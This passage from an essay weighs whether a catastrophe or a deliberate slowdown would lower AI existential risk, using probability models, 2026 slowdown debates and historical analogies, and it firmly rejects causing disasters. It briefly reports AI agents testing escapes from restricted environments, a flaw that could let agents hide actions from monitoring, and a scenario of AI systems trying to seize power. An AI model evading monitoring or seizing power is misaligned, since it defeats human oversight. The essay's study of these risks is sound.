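A 10 per cent risk can mean two things. Building superintelligence might be like rolling a ten-sided die with one fatal side. Or the methods people will use might simply work or not work. Nobody yet knows which, and the 10 per cent would be how likely it seems that they don't. A reader of MacAskill's draft illustrated the difference with coins. A fair coin can land either way on each toss, whereas a coin with two heads or two tails always lands the same way. Someone who hasn't looked at the second coin can find out which kind it is by tossing it once.

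How dangerous a rerun would be after a success depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from an unknown fact. If it comes from chance, the second run is as dangerous as the first. If it comes from an unknown fact, surviving the first run shows that the methods work, and a civilisation that used them again would be safe. There are also cases in between. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent, surviving the first run makes zero more likely, and the estimated risk for a second run falls from 10 to 8.9 per cent.

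| What lies behind a 10% risk | Rerun after a setback that comes before the first attempt | Rerun after a first success |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance, 10% every time | 10% | 10% |
| Even odds that the true risk is 0% or 20% | 10% | 8.9% |
| Fixed fact, 90% likely to be safe | 10% | 0% |

The table assumes that the methods and the people who use them are equally good both times. If so, a catastrophe before the first attempt leaves the risk at 10 per cent in every row, because nobody has yet tried anything that would reveal the answer. MacAskill accepted the reader's point, and thought that engineered pandemics depended more on chance than alignment did. His extra risk from reruns is therefore too high to the extent that success at alignment depends on an unknown fact rather than chance. This correction does not support the hope that an early catastrophe would lower the risk.

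If market and military competition pushes people out of decisions whenever AI is cheaper or faster, it would do so in 2150 for the same reasons as in 2050. A delay would only postpone this unless people changed the rules in the meantime.

The risk could also depend on what people do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends on how carefully companies train their systems, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison with dice that have a fixed probability of disaster. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he needs it to be true to justify building the technology at all. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make the risk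 much worse, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution would bring it down to an acceptable level.

If Amodei is right, a delay helps only to the extent that it leads people to make better choices. But if AI would be dangerous however careful people were, only deciding not to build it would help, and a delay would just give people time to find that out.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also delay AI without a disaster. A deliberate slowdown would preserve the researchers, the institutions and the AI systems they need to study, so the extra time could be used to make AI safer. In 2026, leading developers came to support this proposal, which had previously come mostly from outsiders.

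In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most capable AI systems. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need. The letter says the world currently lacks these tools, Fortune (2026) reports. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask for a stop or a pause.

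The signatories wanted coordination because AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two insurers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that AI development may soon need to slow down, and that no company can risk doing so alone.

Companies nevertheless slowed down on their own after things went wrong. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later disclosed that it began a broader pause in September and ended it on 1 October, when it resumed training its most advanced models.

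The second pause shows what even a short delay can achieve when the researchers and machines are still there. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything affecting the safeguards on its products, but neither organisation had verified this. The pause reduced some known problems, though nobody outside the company can yet say by how much.

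Governments also caused delays. According to Fortune, export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages after officials examined its capabilities. But a later release does not necessarily slow development, because a company can keep training its next model while the last one waits for approval.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly, rather than stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees, so that they could check what it does. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments' help where the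 law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

Amodei's claim is much more optimistic than the 2022 paper, in which a two-year delay would lower a 50% risk by two percentage points. Both could be right if safety research has since become more productive, as Bostrom would expect once researchers can examine very capable systems. But Amodei's claim is a judgment, and he leads a company that would keep building AI throughout the slowdown.

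Suppose for illustration that he is right and that two years of slower progress cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. If other dangers add 0.1 per cent a year, the total is about 5.2 per cent. Now suppose a catastrophe somehow also halved the risk to 5 per cent for the survivors' descendants. With a 95 per cent chance of recovery, the total would be about 9.8 per cent. The deliberate delay leaves a much lower total risk for the same improvement in safety because it doesn't put recovery at risk, and it also doesn't kill anyone.

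A deliberate slowdown could fail in ways that a catastrophe could not. A company can abandon a slowdown as soon as a competitor moves ahead, but a decision alone can't restore a destroyed chip factory. If companies stopped training larger models while factories went on making chips, computing power would become cheap and plentiful. The 2022 paper calls this a hardware overhang and argues that it would raise the risk, because many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

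Politics may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and also promised to admit outside evaluators. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, and Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, so the slowdown still depended largely on companies' choices.

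Slowing the most capable systems would do little by itself to prevent a gradual loss of control. Insurers, for example, can already replace their clerks with existing software. A delay could help indirectly by prolonging the period in which employers and governments still need people's work and have to listen to them. That would give legislators more time to pass laws on human oversight or on taxing AI-run firms, if they used it for that.

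### Why this is no case for a catastrophe

Nothing in these models gives anyone a reason to cause a catastrophe or to hope for one. With moderate estimates, a catastrophe raises the total risk unless the second attempt is a good deal safer than the first. But the objection to causing or hoping for one cannot rest on this calculation alone, because someone very pessimistic about AI could get a different result. If the risk on the first attempt is 50 per cent and the chance of recovering from the catastrophe is 95 per cent, the catastrophe lowers the total risk as long as the risk on the second attempt is below about 47 per cent. A person who was sure that today's companies were unusually reckless might believe that it would be.

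That person would be staking billions of lives on three numbers that nobody knows. Estimates of the first-run risk vary enormously, no one has ever observed a recovery from a global collapse, and the rerun risk depends on what a society that does not exist would be like. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends what Bostrom calls robustly positive actions, which are very likely to do good across a wide range of possible futures. It includes safety research and keeping the peace, but not slowing AI down, because a slowdown might backfire. Starting a war or a pandemic would fail this test far more badly, because it would cause certain harm for a speculative benefit.

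The formulas also measure only whether civilisation eventually reaches a good future. They leave out the people who would starve and the fact that none of them had agreed to die for someone else's forecast. Most moral views hold that killing innocent people as a means to an end is wrong, even if the end is very good. Kaczynski's murders would have been just as wrong if his predictions about machines had been accurate. People who count only consequences should reach the same conclusion here, because a deliberate slowdown could provide the useful part of the delay with a tiny fraction of the harm.

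The models even support preventing disasters. By MacAskill's figures, nuclear war matters several times more for the long-run future than its direct risk suggests, and the 2022 paper lists peace among the conditions that make it easier to develop AI safely.

A person can still accept that a catastrophe would have some helpful effect on AI without being glad of it. Many historians think the Black Death helped raise wages in 14th-century England, because landowners had to compete for the surviving workers. They do not regard the plague as good for English peasants, since it killed roughly a third to a half of them.

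## Whether survivors would handle AI better or worse

If civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of recovering from a catastrophe, its second attempt at advanced AI would have to be about twice as safe as the first for the catastrophe to lower the total risk. MacAskill expects the second attempt to be less safe. He thinks today's society is on course to handle AI unusually well, although he calls this a low bar, and unusually good performances are usually followed by more ordinary ones. His illustrative figures are a 5 per cent risk on the first attempt and 20 per cent on the second. Someone who thinks today's companies and governments are handling AI unusually badly could use the same reasoning to expect an improvement.

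A better estimate would have to account for what the survivors still knew, whether they were at war, who governed them, how much they needed machines, and what they learned from the disaster.

### What would happen to alignment research

MacAskill argues that survivors would lose most of today's knowledge about alignment unless people prepare. Researchers keep nearly all of it in digital files. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away, so an unpowered drive may start losing data after a few years. Magnetic hard drives last longer, but after decades of disuse they often need repair by specialists in a dust-free room. Some archives should survive, such as the code that GitHub, a company that hosts software, has stored in the Arctic on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. But survivors might have no working computers to run the code on, because capacitors dry out,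 solder joints crack, and some advanced systems won't run until they contact the manufacturer's servers.

Much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of experienced researchers, who know which training methods work in practice and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. Suppose five people know how to run a particular safety test, and a catastrophe kills 99 per cent of humanity at random. The chance that at least one of the five survives is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If 50,000 people know how to repair an electric motor, about 500 of them would survive.

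Readers who commented on MacAskill's draft were more optimistic. One thought that the most important technical ideas would fit in a small book, though survivors would have to do a lot of work to apply them. A book is much more likely to survive than an expert. If libraries hold 1,000 copies and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is over 99.99 per cent. Another reader pointed out that people can preserve a file for a century by repeatedly copying it to new devices, provided they can still find or make working drives.

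A third reader expected survivors to search hard for old records, because knowing which inventions would succeed could make someone rich. Survivors would also know that an earlier civilisation had built powerful AI, so their governments could start preparing much sooner than today's did.

However, the profit motive applies more to building AI than to making it safe. A manual for training powerful models could be worth a fortune, while a report on a failed safety test would probably earn its finder nothing. The same reader noted that investors might fund AI earlier the second time, so it might advance even faster than it does now.

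Another commenter suggested asking how much knowledge of alignment would survive compared with knowledge of how to build capable AI. Suppose survivors with computers but no records need 60 years to build dangerously capable AI and 50 years to learn how to align it. They would know how to align it ten years before they could build it. If surviving books cut the time to build it to 30 years but the time to learn alignment only to 45, the books would make the survivors less safe, because they could build dangerous AI 15 years before they knew how to align it.

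Knowledge of how to build powerful AI is hard to separate from knowledge of how to align it. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make models both more capable and better behaved. People who rediscovered how to build powerful AI would therefore probably rediscover some alignment methods too. Nobody knows whether those methods would be enough to align superintelligence.

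If the setback came after people had solved alignment, as in MacAskill's main case, survivors could lose a complete solution, so they would have a strong reason to keep their aligned AI systems running. One commenter thought they would very likely succeed, because the systems could tell them how. After a catastrophe today, survivors would have only partial results to lose, but no aligned superintelligence to help. Printing the main findings would be a cheap precaution in either case. MacAskill recommends acid-free paper and microfilm, which people can read with simple tools.

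### War and the race to build AI

Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is reducing suffering, argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that catastrophes would make AI development more reckless. Most catastrophes would leave survivors. The median estimates in a 2008 expert survey he cites were a 10 per cent chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people by 2100 and a 1 per cent chance of them killing everyone.

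In his account, a disaster on that scale disrupts societies and makes war more likely. Countries at war spend heavily on technology, take risks to get it first, and stop trusting one another. A government that expects its enemy to finish first is unlikely to spend an extra year on safety tests.

Tomasik's evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people during the Second World War and cost about $26 billion in 2013 prices. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China developed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and India, Pakistan and Israel developed theirs during conflicts with their neighbours.

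All these countries still had working industries, though, and war speeds up only the technologies that the combatants still have the means to develop. The danger of a race would therefore be greatest after a milder catastrophe, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips but left rival governments with data centres and engineers. After a general collapse, it might be centuries before anyone could build advanced AI, and by then the hostility might have disappeared, as it did between Denmark and Sweden, which fought many wars against each other and are now allies.

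Whether war leads to more war is also uncertain. Tomasik thinks it usually does, and says the Second World War would not have happened without the First. But after the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations to prevent another world war, and France and West Germany became close partners within a generation. The United States was rich enough to help pay for Western Europe's reconstruction, but a catastrophe that ruined every major country would leave nobody able to do the same.

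Tomasik considers whether a shared disaster would encourage cooperation. In a 1954 experiment at Robbers Cave, a summer camp in Oklahoma, two hostile groups of boys began to work together when they faced problems that neither group could solve alone. Countries might do the same after a catastrophe, and the institutions they built could later help them agree on rules for AI. Tomasik describes a version of this idea about climate change as extremely speculative. The boys all benefited from solving their problems, whereas a government in an AI race may believe it would gain more by winning than by cooperating.

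Tomasik's essay also asks whether preventing catastrophes is good according to negative utilitarianism, a moral view that gives priority to reducing suffering. People who hold this view may fear human survival, because a civilisation that spread through space could spread suffering too. Tomasik tentatively concluded that preventing catastrophes was still worthwhile, since it would make the future more cooperative. In a note added in July 2015, he was less hopeful about this, because some catastrophes, such as an attack with engineered diseases, might kill everyone instead of just causing conflict. He therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce existential risks from sources other than AI. He did not withdraw his argument that catastrophes lead to war and reckless AI development. His essay also says that people should never support catastrophes, even if they turned out to improve the distant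 future.

### Democracy and values after a collapse

Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, expected survivors to have worse institutions. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), he observed that science, democracy and tolerance had advanced more in the past few centuries than ever before, and that historians do not agree why. Since that progress began, no disaster had killed much more than 5 per cent of the world's population. He compared civilisation to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees and could not be confident that it would grow normally after losing 40 per cent of its branches.

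Beckstead thought that misaligned superintelligence would be much more likely if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it in a violent world, under an authoritarian government. He considered the objection that a catastrophe might set industry back further than science and social progress, leaving people wiser by the time they developed advanced AI. He replied that it's hard to prepare for AI decades ahead, because nobody knows what work it will take, whereas good people and institutions are useful whatever happens. A reader answered that extra time might improve the people and institutions too. Beckstead doubted that a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress.

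MacAskill (2025) makes a similar case in *Better Futures*. A catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect it to be if history were rerun. He also expects a catastrophe to worsen people's values, making people less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2026) disputes how confident anyone should be about this. The post first considers where people would survive a nuclear winter. The least affected places would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. This list comes partly from AI chatbots, but a study cited in the post also counts Australia, New Zealand and Iceland among the most resilient islands. *Democratic Resilience*,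 part of a literature review on societal collapse, adds that societies with more public participation have tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions.

The post then argues that what matters most is which community industrialises first and spreads. It says this community would probably be democratic, citing *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for the claim that democratic and inclusive institutions help economies grow in the long run. But according to a summary of the book that Tomasik quotes, countries run for the benefit of a small elite can also grow while they are far behind the most advanced technology. Survivors rebuilding industry from old books would be that far behind, as South Korea and Taiwan were when they industrialised under authoritarian governments.

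OscarD also had Anthropic's model Claude list 74 major civilisations and judge how democratic each was and whether it had copied an earlier democracy. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. If each isolated community had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance that at least one of 30 would do so would be about 80 per cent. The post acknowledges that this is weak evidence. Historians disagree about which societies count as democracies, and a single democracy among 30 communities might not be the one that built AI.

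People who loot and kill might do best in the first months after a collapse, but communities that cooperate might do better over several years. Survivors would also remember much about the world before the collapse. After a century, people in New Zealand would probably still know that their ancestors had elected their governments and thought slavery wrong. OscarD expects survivors' values to be about as good as today's, and their society to be probably democratic, though somewhat less so on average than today's world.

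But democracy and good values would have to return before advanced AI arrived. One commenter on the post warned that a worldwide dictatorship could make itself permanent, and that even an otherwise temporary decline in values could last forever if people built the worse values into AI. If a society needed 150 years to restore democracy but only 100 to build superintelligence, it might never become democratic again.

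It is also unclear how much democracy would help. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, a democracy, and they have been racing one another. But voters and courts could still protect people whose work was no longer needed, whereas a dictator could ignore those people.

### Scarce workers and cheap machines

Mass deaths make workers scarce, which can give the survivors more bargaining power, as in England after the Black Death. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but largely failed. By the mid-15th century, a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague.

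Scarcity did not help workers everywhere. In much of eastern Europe, landowners eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. In Egypt, too few people remained to maintain the irrigation system, and the historian Stuart Borsch argues that wages fell. Scarce workers gain only if they can leave for a better offer and somebody can afford to make one. Even in England, landowners could avoid paying high wages by turning fields into sheep pasture, because one shepherd could manage land that had employed many ploughmen.

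Machines could replace far more workers than sheep did. If a machine costs *K* to install and *r* a year to run, and the worker it replaces earns *w* a year, the machine pays for itself in

*K* / (*w* − *r*) years.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns €30,000 a year, and a robot that could do the job costs €100,000 to install and €20,000 a year to run. The robot would take ten years to pay for itself, so the owner keeps the worker. Then a pandemic kills many workers, and the wage rises to €60,000. The robot would now pay for itself in two and a half years, so the owner buys it. When the wage later falls back to €30,000, he keeps the robot because it costs only €20,000 a year to run, so workers have less leverage even after the shortage ends.

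If the robot cost €40,000 a year to run, the owner would hire people again when the wage fell back to €30,000. A shortage of workers therefore leads to lasting replacement only if machines can do the work, still have power and spare parts after the catastrophe, and cost less to run than workers were paid before it. No such machines existed in 1350. After a war that destroyed data centres, survivors could gain bargaining power as English labourers did, but after a pandemic that left the data centres running, they could lose it. AI software is often much cheaper to install than a robot, so even a mild shortage of office workers might lead employers to replace them.

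Covid-19 had both effects. Wages for the lowest-paid American workers rose so fast after 2020 that they reversed about a third of the growth in US wage inequality since 1980, according to the economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew. North American companies also ordered record numbers of industrial robots in 2021 and 2022. Orders fell by about 30 per cent in 2023, but companies could keep the robots they had already bought. Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in 2021 that earlier epidemics had also sped up the adoption of robots, especially when the epidemics were severe and came with a deep recession.

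Covid-19 is a poor guide to a much worse pandemic, however. It killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population, and American employers were short of staff mostly because people had stopped working or changed jobs. Machines also could not do much of the work employers needed people for, such as nursing and cooking. Workers might gain much less from a labour shortage once AI and robots can do these jobs.

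A shortage of workers can also weaken supervision of AI, even when it raises wages. Suppose a region has 100 doctors, who each spend 35 hours a week treating patients and five hours checking an AI system's work. If a disaster kills half of them and the survivors need as much care as before, 50 doctors working 40 hours a week can provide only 2,000 of the 3,500 hours of treatment required. The AI system would have to provide the other 1,500 hours, and no doctor would have time to check its work. The doctors could demand much higher salaries, but they would have less control over their patients' care.

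The reader of MacAskill's draft who pointed out that robots don't fall ill also said that a few AI systems could preserve expertise in almost every field. That might make setbacks less severe, but it would also increase dependence on AI, because people kept alive by machines through a pandemic would probably trust them with more decisions afterwards.

### Disasters as warnings

A catastrophe might frighten survivors into being more careful. MacAskill doubts this, and says in his comments on reruns that the 1918 influenza pandemic did not make the world better prepared for Covid-19. One commenter disagreed, betting that the Covid-19 response was better than it would have been if no major pandemic had ever happened, and citing how quickly scientists developed effective vaccines as an example.

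The 1918 pandemic did have some influence on later planning. American health officials studied which cities had closed schools and banned gatherings in 1918 and how many people had died in each, and in 2007 they recommended similar measures for future pandemics. But the Covid-19 vaccines owed more to recent research, including work on other coronaviruses. A more recent warning, South Korea's 2015 outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS, seems to have helped more. South Korea afterwards changed its rules to allow faster approval of new tests, and when Covid-19 arrived five years later, the country was testing large numbers of people within weeks.

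Even a recent disaster may not make people better prepared for the next one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19. He thinks it is worse prepared in some ways, because pandemics have become a partisan issue and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

Beckstead adds that people learn mainly about the kind of disaster they have suffered. Campaigners often mention the 1918 pandemic when they call for better protection against diseases, but people learned little from it about the danger of nuclear weapons. One reader suggested that a disaster caused by poor cooperation between countries might teach a broader lesson. Beckstead replied that such failures had contributed to many devastating wars, which had not made it much easier for countries to cooperate on climate change. If he is right, survivors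 of a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would learn little about AI.

A catastrophe caused by AI would be a much more relevant warning. MacAskill imagines people stopping AI systems that try to seize power, but only after the fight has destroyed power grids or led to nuclear war. Survivors might then ban advanced AI. He calls this kind of public reaction a "Butlerian backlash", a term that recalls the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

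In one of his more speculative scenarios, near-disasters with AI lead to a ban while birth rates keep falling. By 2400 only a few hundred million people remain, and they can no longer make advanced chips. When the population grows again, people face the dangers of AI a second time. A commenter doubted that the population would fall so far, because groups that had many children would gradually replace those that did not.

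A ban would be easiest to enforce soon after a catastrophe, when hardly anyone could build advanced AI anyway. The ban would have to last until many countries could build such AI, perhaps a century later, when nobody alive would remember the disaster. By then each government might also fear that a rival was secretly breaking the ban.

Governments can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed how terrible nuclear weapons were, but also how powerful. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but it could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb three years later. If an AI system came close to defeating a major country, other governments might want one like it. So far, warning signs from AI have affected development only briefly. OpenAI's pauses after the incidents of 2026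 lasted weeks.

### Effects on the three human capacities

The table compares each factor's likely effects with what would have happened without the catastrophe. A weaker capacity to build AI delays the danger, while weaker supervision or leverage increases it once people can build advanced AI again.

| Factor | Capacity to build AI | Capacity to supervise AI | Leverage from work | Strength of the evidence |
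|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Weaker, though books and old files would speed recovery | Weaker, especially if alignment research is harder to recover than training methods | Stronger for the few remaining experts | Good on the decay of storage, weak on which ideas would survive |
| War and hostility | Stronger if industry survives, weaker if it does not | Weaker, because governments hurry | Stronger while armies need people, weaker once machines can fight | Moderate, mainly from nuclear weapons programmes |
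| Changed institutions | Unclear | Probably weaker | Weaker if workers can't strike or leave | Weak and disputed |
| Fewer people, with most machines destroyed | Weaker | Weaker, though there is also less AI to supervise | Usually stronger if workers can move and the economy still functions | Moderate, from the different results of the Black Death |
| Fewer people, with most machines intact | Slightly weaker | Much weaker | Stronger at first, then weaker if machines are cheap to run | Weak, mainly from Covid-19 and earlier epidemics |
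| Warning from a disaster unrelated to AI | Little change | Little change | Little change | Moderate, from the limited lessons of past pandemics and wars |
| Warning from a disaster caused by AI | Weaker while a ban lasts, stronger if governments race instead | Stronger if people remember the disaster | Stronger while a ban keeps people in their jobs | Weak, because no such disaster has happened |
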